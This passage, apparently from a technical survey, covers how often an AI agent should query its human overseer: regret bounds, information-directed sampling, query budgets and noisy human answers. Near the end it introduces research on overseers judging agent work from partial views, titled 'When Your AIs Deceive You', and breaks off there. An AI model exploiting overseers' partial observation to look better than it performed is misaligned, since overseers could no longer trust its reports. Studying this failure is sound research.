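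In the example with g = 1/2 and c = 2, the ratio is 3 in every round until the agent asks. There are three such rounds on average, including the one with the question, so the ratios add up to 9. The total information is 1 bit, so the bound is √9 = 3. The actual expected regret is 2(c − g) = 3, which equals the bound.

Russo and Van Roy proved that λ is at most 1/2 under full information and at most k/2 in a bandit with k actions, when H uses natural logarithms. IDS has the smallest ratio of any mix by definition, so the ratio of any other mix is an upper bound on it. Their proof uses posterior sampling as the other mix. When posterior sampling has an infinite ratio, any mix with a finite ratio can be used to prove a bound instead, and the agent never has to act on that mix.

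A bound on the ratio that holds for every prior also limits worst-case regret, because Lattimore and Szepesvári proved that minimax regret equals Bayesian regret under the worst prior. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) uses this argument for bandits whose losses are convex functions of the action.

### Easy and hard games

Kirschner and colleagues use a version of IDS that doesn't need a prior. The agent keeps a *confidence set*, the range of values of θ that fit the signals so far. It replaces the expected regret with the largest regret possible under any θ in this set, and the fall in entropy with a formula for how much an action's signal would shrink the set. When each question measures the same unknown number with the same noise, the j-th question gains about 1/(2j) in information. A million questions then gain only about 7 in total, in natural units, so the second factor in the bound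 stays small.

In an easy game, some informative action has a regret no larger than the agent's remaining uncertainty about the best action, up to a constant. The ratio then stays below 8αβ, where α is the local alignment constant and β is the squared radius of the confidence set. With γ for the total information gain, the regret is at most

√(8αβγn),

plus a constant. Both β and γ grow only logarithmically with n, so the regret is of order n^(1/2) apart from logarithmic factors.

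The same argument fails in a hard game. With silent work and a pure query, the ratio is 4g(c − g)/I. As the agent learns, the information gain I from one more question can shrink as fast as g², because it is only guaranteed to be at least g²/α, ignoring logarithmic factors. The ratio can then be as large as 4αc/g, which grows without limit as g approaches zero.

Kirschner and colleagues deal with this through a generalised ratio, which Lattimore and György introduced in 2020. It has the cube of the regret on top instead of the square. Since the IDS mix has a regret of 2g and asks with probability g/(c − g), its cubed ratio is

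(2g)³ / (p I) = 8g²(c − g)/I ≤ 8αc.

This limit does not depend on g. The regret in each round is now the cube root of the cubed ratio times the information gain of the mix. The average of n cube roots is at most the cube root of their average, so the total regret is at most (8αcγ)^(1/3) n^(2/3). The exponent and the factor c^(1/3) agree with the earlier heuristic for hard games. The full theorem covers any globally observable game and has the bound

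n^(2/3) × [ 54αβγ(Δ + 4B) ]^(1/3),

again plus a constant. Here α is the global alignment constant, Δ is the largest difference in average loss between two actions, and B limits how far θ can be from the agent's initial guess.

The agent still minimises the ratio that uses squared regret. The mix of actions that does this also keeps the ratio that uses cubed regret to at most twice its smallest possible value, so the agent doesn't need to know whether its game is easy or hard.

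These guarantees are loose over realistic horizons. With one unknown number and every scale in the problem set to 1, the regret bound for hard games is about 540,000 over a million rounds, while the heuristic gives about 10,000. An agent that always took the worst action would have a regret of 1,000,000.

### A bound for an agent with a user

Jeon and Van Roy applied IDS to the problem of the kitchens, in which the agent learns about the food by ordering and about the person's tastes only by asking. For k actions, counting both orders and questions, they proved that the Bayesian regret of IDS is at most

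√(33 ln(4n)) × k^(3/4) × n^(3/4).

This bound grows more slowly than n, so an agent using IDS eventually does about as well as one that knew the best kitchen. However, the bound becomes informative only after very many rounds. With 16 kitchens and 16 questions, k = 32. Regret in one round is at most 2, so no method's regret can exceed 2n, and the bound is below 2n only after about 1.1 billion rounds. An agent that never asks has a regret of about 0.30n, and the bound falls below that only after about four trillion rounds.

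Much of this comes from one step in the proof. Jeon and Van Roy compare IDS with an agent that picks a kitchen by posterior sampling, then asks about that kitchen with probability ε instead of ordering from it. They show that the information ratios of IDS add up to at most kn/ε + 32ε²n² for any ε up to 1/2, and that the total information gain is at most k ln(4n). For large n, they then set ε = (k/n)^(1/2). The sum is smallest, however, at ε = (k/64n)^(1/3), where it equals 6k^(2/3) n^(4/3). With that choice, their own inequality gives

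√(6 ln(4n)) × k^(5/6) × n^(2/3).

This sharper bound follows from the paper's Theorem 20 by elementary calculus, though the paper does not include it. For 16 kitchens, the bound falls below 2n after about 600,000 rounds, and after about 300 million rounds it falls below the regret of never asking.

Jeon and Van Roy also ran IDS on 10 random problems with 16 kitchens each. They compared it with two agents that try every order and every question equally often for a fixed number of rounds, then always choose the kitchen that looks best. One agent explores for 3,200 rounds, trying each option 100 times, and the other for 16,000 rounds, trying each 500 times. Calculating from the prior, this phase alone adds about 3,400 to the first agent's regret and 17,000 to the second's. These agents still failed to find the best kitchen in a significant share of the problems, so their regret kept growing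 in proportion to n. The regret of IDS grew much more slowly, with a slope close to 1/2 on a log-log plot.

Jeon and Van Roy's version of IDS has a weakness that Russo and Van Roy's does not, because it counts information about all the unknown facts and preferences rather than only information about which action is best. Suppose one kitchen sends spicy food exactly half the time. Its average loss is 1/2 whatever the person likes, so the person's taste for its food doesn't affect the decision. But if the agent has asked about this kitchen less often than about the others, a question about it still has the largest information gain in Jeon and Van Roy's version.

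Russo and Van Roy warn against this with the example of a shop that can display its whole range. Showing everything is always best, because the customer then picks their favourite. But a shop that values all information about the customer may hide the favourite to learn their second choice. Kirschner and colleagues' standard measure has the same fault. They also offer a *directed* version, which counts only information along the direction in which the most extreme plausible values of θ lead to different choices, and prove the same bounds for it.

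### Is the true rate n^(1/2)?

Based on the measured slope, Jeon and Van Roy conjecture that IDS has regret of order (kn)^(1/2) in their problem, as in an ordinary bandit. This seems to conflict with the lower bound for hard games. If the agent knows from its prior that two kitchens differ by about n^(−1/3), but not which is better, every method has regret of order n^(2/3).

However, the conjecture concerns a specific prior in which every chance of spicy food and every taste is equally likely, so very small gaps are rare. The following calculation for two kitchens is an unpublished heuristic that ignores constants and logarithmic factors.

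The earlier estimate of the regret for a gap Δ was min(c/Δ², Δn). If every gap between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the average regret is of order n^(1/3). The two terms are equal at Δ = (c/n)^(1/3). Gaps below this value contribute ½ c^(2/3) n^(1/3) to the average, and gaps above it contribute about c^(2/3) n^(1/3). With c = 1 and a million rounds, the average is about 150, compared with 1,000 for n^(1/2) and 10,000 for the worst gap. Any prior that spreads the gap smoothly, without a spike at zero, gives the same exponent.

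IDS should reach this rate even though the agent does not use n. After q questions, the agent's error is about q^(−1/2). While the agent cannot tell which kitchen is better, g is about as large as this error, and the agent asks with probability about g/c. After t rounds, it has therefore asked about (t/c)^(2/3) questions. It resolves a gap of Δ after about 1/Δ² questions, which takes about c/Δ³ rounds, and rarely asks after that. An agent that plans with the horizon in mind needs about the same numbers of questions and rounds.

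So the conjectured n^(1/2) does not contradict the lower bound, and for two kitchens its dependence on n may even be too pessimistic. The experiment can't be used to choose between n^(1/2) and n^(1/3), because in a single problem the heuristic's regret grows like n^(2/3) for the first c/Δ³ rounds and then levels off, so the slope passes through 1/2 as it falls. With c = 1.8 and a gap of 0.05, the levelling off starts after about 14,000 rounds for two kitchens, and it should start later for 16.

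Ten problems are also too few to measure the average. In the million-round example, a third of the average regret comes from gaps below 0.01, and a sample of ten has a 90 per cent chance of containing no gaps that small. The heuristic does not address how regret depends on the number of kitchens, which is a separate part of the conjecture.

### Computing the mix

Once the agent knows G and I for each action, it can find the best mix by using a formula to find the best probability for each pair of actions, then keeping the pair with the smallest ratio. With 1,000 actions, there are 499,500 pairs. Kirschner and colleagues found a shortcut that only pairs the action that looks best with each of the others, which leaves 999 pairs. The resulting ratio is at most 4/3 of the smallest one. In easy games, the shortcut raises the bound on regret by about 15 per cent.

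Computing G and I is harder. When there are only a few possible truths, the agent can sum over them using the steps Russo and Van Roy give. In general, it has to average over every combination of unknown preferences, and no efficient method covers all cases. Two of Russo and Van Roy's algorithms average over samples from the posterior instead. In Kirschner and colleagues' linear version, the computation per round can be kept roughly proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of unknown preferences.

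The agent needs more computation when it plans its questions around the contexts it expects to meet, such as moments when the person is already reviewing a draft, because it has to choose a mix for every context at once. Kirschner and colleagues' analysis suggests that this takes about t² steps of an iterative method in round t, or a million steps in round 1,000.

### Learning from preferences

Language models learn what people want largely through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people choose between pairs of outputs and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025) adapted IDS to this setting in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*. In each episode, their agent carries out a task in two ways and learns which one the person prefers. They proved that its Bayesian regret over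 n episodes is of order n^(1/2), apart from logarithmic factors. They also give an approximate version that needs less computation and runs on standard reinforcement learning software.

The n^(1/2) rate fits the earlier classification, because comparing two usable attempts is an easy form of oversight. The agent receives a preference in each episode at no extra loss, so it never has to decide whether to ask.

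Qi and colleagues also replace the ratio with a sum. Their agent maximises its expected reward plus a fixed weight times the information gain. A single action always maximises this sum, so an agent choosing between pure queries and silent work would ask in every round until the information gain fell below a threshold, and then never again. By the same kind of heuristic as before, the weight would have to grow like n^(2/3) to keep the regret at that order, so the designer would have to know the horizon, which the ratio does not require.

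*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment so far, in which Google DeepMind trained a nine-billion-parameter language model on choices between pairs of responses. For each prompt, the model writes 16 responses. A hundred small networks, started from different random weights, predict which response in each pair a person would choose. The system asks the person about the pair on which these predictions vary most. For a prompt about the sentiment of a sentence, it would ask the person to choose between "positive" and "Neutral" rather than between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

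The variation between the networks' predictions distinguishes doubt that an answer can reduce from doubt that it can't. The system asks when the predictions differ. If all the networks predict that a person would choose either response half the time, it has no reason to ask, even though the person's choice is uncertain.

This method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the performance of a standard method with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate that a million choices with the new method would match a billion with the standard one. Some of the tenfold saving comes from updating the model continually as choices arrive, which the standard method does not do, rather than from asking better questions. A larger language model trained to imitate human raters made the choices, so the saving with real people may differ.

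A forerunner, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), had its best results with a form of posterior sampling that picks both responses in a pair. This works because a response can be both informative to ask about and good as an answer. Like Qi and colleagues' agent, both systems receive a choice between responses every time, so they address which question to ask but not whether to ask one.

Other recent work aims questions at what the agent most needs to know. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) observe that people teaching a robot attend to some aspects of a task and neglect others. Their robot asks about the neglected aspects and explains to the person what each question is about. In simulation, when the robot could ask only a few questions, targeting them improved results by up to 30.8 per cent over a standard method.

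*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) does assign a penalty to each question. It adds optional questions to posterior sampling, and its core idea is that the agent considers asking only when the two highest expected rewards are close. Closeness is a poor substitute for information gain. If the agent has learned that two restaurants are almost equally good, their expected rewards stay close, but another question about them is worth almost nothing. A question could be well worth the penalty when one restaurant looks much better on average but the agent has little evidence about either, even though their expected rewards are far apart.

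## Setting a query budget

Under information-directed sampling, the number of questions depends on the agent's beliefs, and nobody sets it in advance. Designers often need a number anyway, because the overseer may want to know how much time the agent will take up, or because the agent's beliefs may be too complicated for it to compute an information ratio. A *query budget* is a limit or schedule for how many questions the agent may ask its overseer. In the worst case, the right budget grows with the horizon, but more slowly.

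### Schedules that fail

Jeon and Van Roy show that three simple schedules lead to regret proportional to n in their problem of the kitchens.

The first is a fixed asking period. Suppose the agent has at least a probability δ of asking one or more questions in every stretch of τ rounds. Each question has a loss of 2, and the best kitchen has an average loss of at most 1, so each question adds at least 1 to the regret. Over n rounds, the total regret is at least about δn/τ. An agent that keeps asking once every 100 lunches, even when it has almost nothing left to learn, has a regret of at least 10,000 over a million lunches and 10 million over a billion.

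The second is a constant exploration rate, where the agent takes every action with at least a fixed probability ε in every round. This agent keeps asking too, and it also keeps ordering from kitchens it knows the person dislikes.

The third, used by the two agents compared with IDS, is a single exploratory phase of fixed length, after which the agent always chooses the kitchen that looks best. However long the phase is, the agent may pick the wrong kitchen at the end of it, and it never asks again to correct the mistake. Repeating the phase at regular intervals would let the agent correct it, but that is a fixed asking period again.

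In all three results, the schedule stays fixed as n goes to infinity. A designer who roughly knows the horizon can choose a schedule to suit it. Over a million rounds, asking every hundredth round means 10,000 questions, which is n^(2/3), the order of regret that no method can avoid in a hard game. Asking every hundredth round would be too often over a billion rounds and not often enough over a thousand.

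The results also assume that the person's tastes never change. If those tastes drift, an agent that stops asking will have outdated information about them, so it may be better to keep asking at a steady rate.

### One phase of the right length

A single phase of questions works well if its length grows with n. The following estimate is an unpublished calculation for the simplest case, in which the agent chooses between two folders, each question adds c to its regret, and the messages are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The agent asks about q messages and then puts the rest in the folder that was right more often.

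Suppose the better folder loses Δ less per message. As in the earlier heuristic for hard games, a middling gap does the most harm. The worst case here is a Δ of about 0.75/√q, where the agent has a 23 per cent chance of picking the wrong folder. Its expected regret from filing is then about 0.17/√q per message, so the total is about

cq + 0.17n/√q.

The worst-case regret is smallest when the agent asks q = (0.085n/c)^(2/3) questions. With c = 1 and a million messages, the agent should ask about 1,900 questions, which gives a worst-case regret of about 5,800. If it asks only 700, the regret is about 7,100. Both the best number of questions and the resulting regret grow as n^(2/3), so the third schedule's problem is the fixed length of the phase.

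Balagopalan and colleagues included a method of this kind in their test of choosing between a cheap and an expensive language model. They set the length of the phase to n^(2/3), about 540 for their 12,648 questions, times a multiplier between 0.1 and 10. The method was competitive, even though its regret should grow faster than their own method's. They attribute its competitiveness to having little data for a model with 138 input features. They also picked the best multiplier for each method after seeing the results, which a designer setting a budget in advance can't do.

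Asking all the questions in a single early phase relies on later messages being like the early ones. If the person changes jobs after 2,000 messages and starts to receive different mail, the agent will have no questions left to ask about it.

### Spreading the questions out

An agent can protect itself against such changes by spreading its questions over the whole horizon. The theory of this is *label-efficient prediction*, which Helmbold and Panizza proposed in 1997. In each round, a forecaster chooses one of N options and sees the outcome only if it asks. *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2005) shows how small the regret can be for a fixed number of questions, whatever the sequence of outcomes.

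Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, describe a method that achieves this rate. To ask about m questions in n rounds, the agent does the following:

1. It gives every option a weight of 1 at the start. In each round, it chooses an option with probability proportional to its weight.
2. It then asks with probability ε = m/n, whatever has happened so far.
3. If it asks, the reply shows how much each option would have lost. The agent multiplies each option's weight by e^(−η × loss/ε), where η is a fixed learning rate. Dividing by ε makes up for the rounds in which it did not ask.

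The expected regret from the agent's choices is at most

nη/(2ε) + (ln N)/η.

The first term is large if the agent overreacts to single replies, and the second is large if it learns too slowly. The best learning rate is η = √(2ε ln N/n), which makes the two terms equal. Their sum is then

n√(2 ln N/m).

Dividing by n gives an average regret per round of at most √(2 ln N/m), which does not depend on n. With two options and 7,000 replies, this limit is about 0.014, whether the agent handles a million messages or a billion. Similarly, the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on the number of people interviewed and hardly at all on the size of the country.

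No method can do much better in the worst case. For two options, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that every method that asks at most m questions has a regret of at least 0.14n/√m for some sequence of outcomes. They use outcomes that favour one option so slightly that any method still has at least a 28 per cent chance of preferring the wrong one after m replies. These outcomes are independent draws from a fixed distribution, so the lower bound also applies to the single phase, whose regret from filing was about 0.17n/√q. Better timing of the questions can therefore reduce the worst-case regret only slightly for such outcomes.

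The timing needs to be random if the outcomes might follow a pattern. If the agent asks the person about every hundredth message, and their bank sends a statement at the same interval, all the replies might be about bank statements. An agent that decides at random when to ask gets a fair sample of any sequence.

In a "lazy" version of the method, the agent sticks with its current option until it next asks a question, so it changes its behaviour at most as many times as it asks. The same bound on expected regret holds if the outcomes do not depend on what the agent does. The lazy version could be easier for the person to live with, because the agent never changes its habits without first asking something.

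### The budget formula

If each question adds c to the regret, the bound on the total is

cm + n√(2 ln N/m).

Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives the best budget,

m = ( n√(2 ln N) / (2c) )^(2/3).

At this value, the bound on mistakes is exactly twice the cost of the questions, so the total is 3cm. For a million rounds, two options and c = 1, the formula gives about 7,000 questions and a total of about 21,000. Other budgets compare as follows:

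| Questions | Bound on regret from mistakes | Total | Reduction in the bound from one more question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 44,500 | 45,200 | 32 |
| 3,500 | 19,900 | 23,400 | 2.8 |
| 7,000 | 14,100 | 21,100 | 1.0 |
| 14,000 | 10,000 | 24,000 | 0.36 |
| 70,000 | 4,500 | 74,500 | 0.03 |

Asking half or twice as many questions as the formula recommends raises the total by less than 15 per cent, so rough estimates of c and n are good enough. Being wrong by a factor of ten is much worse, especially if the agent asks too many questions rather than too few.

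The last column is useful when the overseer limits the number of questions. If the limit is 700, one more question would lower the bound by 32, far more than the penalty of 1 for asking it, so the designer has a reason to ask for a higher limit.

An agent with eight times as many rounds needs to ask four times as many questions, and its average regret per round is half as large. The share of rounds in which it asks therefore falls as the number of rounds grows, from 7 per cent over a thousand rounds to 0.7 per cent over a million. If the penalty for each question is eight times as large, the agent should ask a quarter as many.

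The number of options matters much less. With 1,000 options instead of two, the budget rises only from 7,000 to about 15,000, because each reply shows how every option would have done. Replies that cover only some of the options are less useful. *Advice-Efficient Prediction with Expert Advice* (Seldin, Bartlett and Crammer, 2013) studies an agent that can consult only M of its N advisers in each round, and gives a regret bound of order √(nN ln N/M) over n rounds. Consulting ten out of a hundred advisers makes this bound about 3.2 times as large as consulting them all. The bound suits an agent that can consult advisers without penalty up to a limit. If each consultation carried a penalty, consulting even one adviser per round would add a total penalty proportional to n.

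If the designer does not know n, the agent can ask in round t with probability 0.47 t^(−1/3), which falls from 4.7 per cent in round 1,000 to 0.47 per cent in round 1,000,000. The number of questions then matches the formula for two options and c = 1, whatever n turns out to be. If the learning rate also falls over time, a similar calculation gives a total bound of about 28,000 over a million rounds, a third higher than the bound when n is known.

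The formula concerns averages, and an overseer may want a firm limit. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove a version in which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent asks at most m questions and its regret from mistakes is at most

2n√(ln N/m) + 6n√(ln(4N/δ)/m).

To stay within 7,000 questions with 99 per cent confidence, the agent aims for about 6,700. This should add little actual regret, but the guaranteed limit on regret over a million rounds is much higher, at about 205,000 compared with 14,000 for the average.

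Much smaller budgets are enough if the designer only wants the average regret per round to shrink to zero eventually. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz proved that the number of questions only needs to grow slightly faster than log n. The textbook's condition is that it grows faster than log₂ n × log₂ log₂ n, which is about 86 at a million rounds. But with 86 questions and two options, the bound still allows an average regret of 0.13 per round, so showing that regret grows more slowly than n is a weak test of a budget.

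Two circumstances reduce the need for questions. If one of the options is never wrong, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's bound falls to the order of n ln(Nn)/m, and the best budget is of order n^(1/2) apart from a logarithmic factor. The agent can also do better if a reply settles the present case. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) covers an agent that can ask which action is best in the current round and then take it. The bound for m questions is

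2 × min( n√(2 ln N/m), n² ln N/m² ).

In those rounds, the agent can beat every fixed option, which makes up for some of its mistakes in other rounds. With 70,000 questions, two options and a million rounds, the bound is about 280 for timely replies and 4,500 for replies that come too late. Below about 7,000 questions, the first term is smaller, so the bound is no better for timely replies than for late ones.

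### Forced exploration

Posterior sampling never makes a pure query, but a designer can force it to. Lattimore and Szepesvári do this in their proof for hard games. With probability 1 − γ, the agent uses posterior sampling, and with probability γ, it picks one of its k actions at random. They set

γ = n^(−1/3) (kv)^(2/3) (½ ln k)^(1/3),

where v is the largest value that the estimation functions need. Unlike a constant exploration rate, γ shrinks as the horizon grows. The Bayesian regret is then at most 3γn for any prior.

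In the spam game with c = 0.6, k is 3 and v is 1. Over a million messages, γ is about 0.017, so the agent asks at least about 5,700 questions, and the bound is the 51,000 given earlier. In the counterexample, where either every message is spam or none is, pure posterior sampling has an expected regret of 500,000. With forced exploration, the agent files about 175 messages on average before its first question, half of them wrongly. After that it knows the answer but still takes random actions, so it asks about 5,700 questions and deliberately misfiles about 5,700 messages. Its total regret is about 9,200.

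The deliberate misfilings are pointless because filing gives no feedback. If the agent uses its forced rounds only for questions, a small change to Lattimore and Szepesvári's proof gives a regret bound of

cm + n√(2 ln 2/m)

for m forced questions. The paper does not include this version. It is exactly the bound from label-efficient prediction with two options, so the budget formula applies unchanged. At c = 0.6, the formula recommends about 9,900 questions, and the bound falls from 51,000 to about 18,000.

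In the counterexample, though, this agent asks roughly 9,900 questions when one would be enough. Its asking rate protects it against the worst case but doesn't fall when the case turns out to be simple.

### Budgets that respond to the answers

Bartók, Zolghadr and Szepesvári (2012), in *An adaptive algorithm for finite stochastic partial monitoring*, let the agent stop asking as soon as the replies have settled the matter. Their method is for outcomes that come from one fixed distribution, and it does not need to know the horizon. In each round t, the agent does the following:

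1. For each pair of neighbouring actions, it estimates the difference in loss from the signals so far and works out a confidence interval for it.
2. If the interval excludes zero, the agent treats the comparison as settled. It then drops every action that cannot be the best one under any mix of outcomes consistent with the settled comparisons.
3. For the comparisons that are still open, it may take actions that only provide information, but only while it has taken each of them fewer than about t^(2/3) times, apart from a logarithmic factor.
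4. Among the actions it may still take, it chooses the one that most reduces the remaining uncertainty.

The cap in step 3 is essential. If two actions are exactly equally good, the interval always includes zero, so without a cap the agent would keep asking about a choice that makes no difference, and its regret would be proportional to n.

In the spam game with c = 0.6, the interval extends about √(ln t/q) to either side of the estimate after q replies. If 70 per cent of the messages are spam, the two ways of filing differ by 0.4, and the agent can tell which is better after about (ln t)/0.16 questions, or about 86 by the millionth message. The cap at that point is about 24,000 questions, so it matters only if the two ways differ by less than about 0.024, meaning that between 48.8 and 51.2 per cent of the messages are spam.

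Bartók and colleagues proved that regret is of order n^(2/3) in every globally observable game, up to logarithmic factors. The order drops to n^(1/2) when the mix of outcomes is not close to a tie between neighbouring actions that the agent cannot compare locally. The agent does not have to know in advance which case applies.

Bartók and colleagues tested the method on dynamic pricing with five prices, a hard game, and compared it with an older method called FeedExp3. The new method had much lower regret when the customers' behaviour was far from any troublesome tie, but FeedExp3 did slightly better when the behaviour was close to one. They consider this a reasonable trade-off for adaptivity, and it probably is for most overseers, since an overseer loses little from the wrong choice when the options are nearly tied.

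*Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023) describes an agent that adapts to easy cases without assuming a fixed data distribution. In each round, the agent predicts yes or no using a set of rules, called experts, and then decides whether to ask for the right answer. It asks more often when the rules disagree.

Suppose the agent has 1,024 candidate rules for recognising spam, one of which is never wrong. It follows the majority of the rules that have made no known mistake. If it saw the correct answer for every email, each of its mistakes would eliminate at least half of the remaining rules, so it could make at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 mistakes.

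Castro and colleagues keep the expected number of mistakes to at most 10 with fewer questions. If a share s of the remaining rules disagrees with the majority, the agent asks with probability 1/log₂(1/s). It always asks if the rules are evenly split, asks half the time if a quarter of them disagree, and doesn't ask if they all agree. If only one rule out of 1,024 disagrees and that rule is right, the agent asks with probability 1/10, so it makes 10 mistakes on average before it sees an answer. That answer eliminates every other rule, so the agent makes no mistakes afterwards. The agent can safely skip asking about most small disagreements because a single answer eliminates so many rules when the minority is right.

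If no rule is perfect, the agent gives each rule a weight and lowers it when a reply shows the rule to be wrong. When rules with a share x of the total weight predict spam, the agent asks with a probability of about 4x(1 − x), plus a small amount that shrinks with the horizon. The main term is 100 per cent at x = 0.5, 36 per cent at x = 0.9 and 4 per cent at x = 0.99. With N rules and n messages, the expected regret from mistakes is at most √(½ n ln N), the same guarantee as for a standard agent that sees every answer. For 1,024 rules and a million messages, this limit is about 1,900.

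If the best rule's average loss over n rounds is at least Δ lower than any other rule's, the agent asks about √n/Δ² questions, ignoring logarithmic factors. If no rule is clearly better, it may have to ask in a large share of the rounds. This is unavoidable because, by the lower bound for label-efficient prediction, no method can guarantee regret of order √n unless its number of questions grows in proportion to n.

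Castro and colleagues assign no penalty to asking a question. They first preserve the worst-case guarantee on regret from mistakes, then ask as few questions as that guarantee allows. If each question does carry a penalty, this order of priorities is wrong in difficult cases, because the total penalty for asking could exceed the loss from the mistakes it prevents. A designer could still use disagreement to decide when to ask and the budget formula to decide how often.

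This table compares the approaches. The scheduled budget assumes two options and c = 1, and the rows with a cap are for the spam game with c = 0.6. The last column includes the penalty for asking questions.

| Budget | Questions in a million rounds | Questions in a billion rounds | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: every hundredth round | 10,000 | 10 million | n |
| Fixed: one phase of 700 questions | 700 | 700 | n |
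| Scheduled: the budget formula | 7,000 | 700,000 | n^(2/3) |
| Adaptive with a cap, 70% spam | 90 | 130 | At most n^(1/2), up to logarithmic factors |
| Adaptive with a cap, 50% spam | 24,000 | 2.7 million | At most n^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors |
| Adaptive by disagreement, best rule ahead by 0.4 | 6,000 | 200,000 | n^(1/2), up to logarithmic factors |
| Adaptive by disagreement, no clear best rule | Up to 1 million | Up to 1 billion | Up to n |

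The adaptive budget with a cap saves the most questions when the person has a clear preference, which is probably the usual situation, but the overseer cannot know in advance whether the agent will ask 90 questions or 24,000. With a scheduled budget, the overseer knows roughly how many to expect. All of these methods assume that each question burdens the person equally, although a person may tire of answering.

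### When every decision is different

Real messages differ, and an agent that can read them should take that into account. It can divide them into classes and give each class its own query budget. Suppose a million messages fall into 1,000 classes of equal size. With c = 1, the formula gives 70 questions per class, or 70,000 in total, and the bound on total regret is about 211,000. This is ten times the bound for a single class containing all the messages, because nothing the agent learns about one class helps it with another.

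The agent can do better by choosing between rules that apply to all messages, such as "file it as spam if it offers a discount and the person has never bought from the sender". One reply shows whether each rule would have been right about that message, so the budget formula still applies, with N as the number of rules. For 1,000 rules, the formula gives 15,000 questions and a bound of about 45,000. If the right rule depends on 20 separate yes-or-no preferences, there are about a million possible rules, and the agent needs about 19,000 questions. The bound compares the agent with the best rule on the list, so the agent can stay within it and still do badly if all the rules are bad.

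Keeping a separate weight for every rule soon becomes impractical. Balagopalan and colleagues let the agent fit a statistical model to the replies instead. For each new message, the model predicts the probabilities of the possible outcomes. In a hard game, the agent takes the action that looks best with probability 1 − ε and a random action otherwise. The regret is of order

(n² k² β² R)^(1/3),

where k is the number of actions and β is the largest value in the estimation functions. R measures how hard the model is to learn, and for a finite list of candidate models it is about the logarithm of their number. How many different messages there are does not matter in itself. Earlier methods could achieve the same dependence on n efficiently only under strong assumptions about the form of the model. The earlier method for general models had to solve an optimisation problem in each round for which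 nobody knows an efficient algorithm, whereas this one only needs a standard regression method.

The share of random actions, ε, is about (kβ)^(2/3) (R/n)^(1/3), so it shrinks at the same rate as in Lattimore and Szepesvári's version of forced exploration. Ignoring constants, it is about 4 per cent for the spam game with c = 0.6, a million messages and 1,000 candidate models. A third of the random actions are questions, or about 13,000. The agent again wastes the rest on filing, which gives it no feedback.

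Refitting a large model after every round would also be slow. If the messages are independent draws from a fixed distribution, a variant of the method needs to refit the model only about log n times over n messages. An agent that refits whenever the number of messages has doubled would refit about 20 times over a million messages.

The main weakness of this rule for hard games is that ε is the same for every message, so the agent is as likely to ask about an obvious lottery scam as about a newsletter that the person might want. Castro and colleagues' agent would ask mostly about the newsletter, because its rules would conflict on that message. Balagopalan and colleagues' rule for easy games, described earlier, does take the message into account. At c = 0.2, asking looks worse than filing by only 0.01 if the model gives a message an 81 per cent chance of being spam, but by 0.19 if the chance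 is 99 per cent, so the agent is more likely to ask about the first message.

Balagopalan and colleagues ran experiments only on easy games. Their method consistently did better than a single exploratory phase on an artificial spam game with ten features per message and c between 0.1 and 0.5. The case for using their hard-game rule to budget pure queries is therefore still entirely theoretical. The theory also requires the true relationship between messages and outcomes to be among the models the agent considers. If it is not, asking more questions may not correct the error.

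Their loss table is the same for every message, so misfiling a court summons counts no more than misfiling a party invitation. They leave open how to extend the method to losses that depend on context. If the agent kept separate budgets for the two kinds of mail, the budget formula suggests that it should ask four times as many questions about the kind where mistakes are eight times as bad, if each question is equally burdensome. This ratio holds only for mistakes that the person can absorb and the agent can learn from, which excludes irreversible ones.

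## What the overseer's answers can and cannot settle

Every query budget relies on a known link between the overseer's replies and their preferences. But people answer carelessly, judge work they have only partly seen, and get tired. Asking more questions makes up for some of these problems but not others.

### Careless answers

Suppose a person answers each question correctly with probability (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for coin flips. Mistakes are independent and equally likely in both directions. Then ρ plays the same role as the clarity of the traveller's replies in the hotel example. The agent needs 1/ρ² times as many questions to detect a given gap, and the heuristic regret in a hard game is about (c/ρ²)^(1/3) n^(2/3). For c = 1 and a million rounds, ignoring constants, the numbers are as follows:

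| Correct answers | ρ | Questions needed for a given gap | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 times | 10,000 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 4 times | 16,000 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 25 times | 29,000 |
| 51% | 0.02 | 2,500 times | 136,000 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough | Proportional to n |

The best query budget grows only as 1/ρ^(2/3), so it roughly triples for a person who is right 60 per cent of the time. The last row includes a person who approves every request without reading it, and such a person makes the game hopeless.

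A designer can estimate ρ from how often people disagree. If two people are equally careless and make their mistakes independently, they disagree with probability d = (1 − ρ²)/2, so ρ² = 1 − 2d. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) reports that annotators and researchers disagreed 23 to 37 per cent of the time in several well-known projects on learning from human feedback. That puts ρ² between 0.54 and 0.26, so those projects needed about two to four times as many answers as they would have from perfect judges. The estimate of ρ is too high if people share misunderstandings, because then they agree on wrong answers.

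Lopsided mistakes do more damage than random ones. Suppose a person calls 30 per cent of their ordinary mail spam, never calls spam ordinary, and receives 40 per cent spam. They reply "spam" to 58 per cent of questions. An agent that trusts the replies files everything as spam and has a regret of 0.2 per message, however many questions it asks. An agent that knows the error rate can calculate the true share of spam as (0.58 − 0.3)/0.7 = 0.4. But an agent cannot learn the error rate from the replies alone, because a person who received 58 per cent spam and made no mistakes would also reply "spam" 58 per cent of the time.

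### Judging work that the overseer has not seen

A careful person's answers can also fail to settle what the agent should do. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a person who compares two runs of an agent's work but sees only part of each, such as a log file. The person forms a belief about what happened and tends to prefer the run with the better expected result under that belief.

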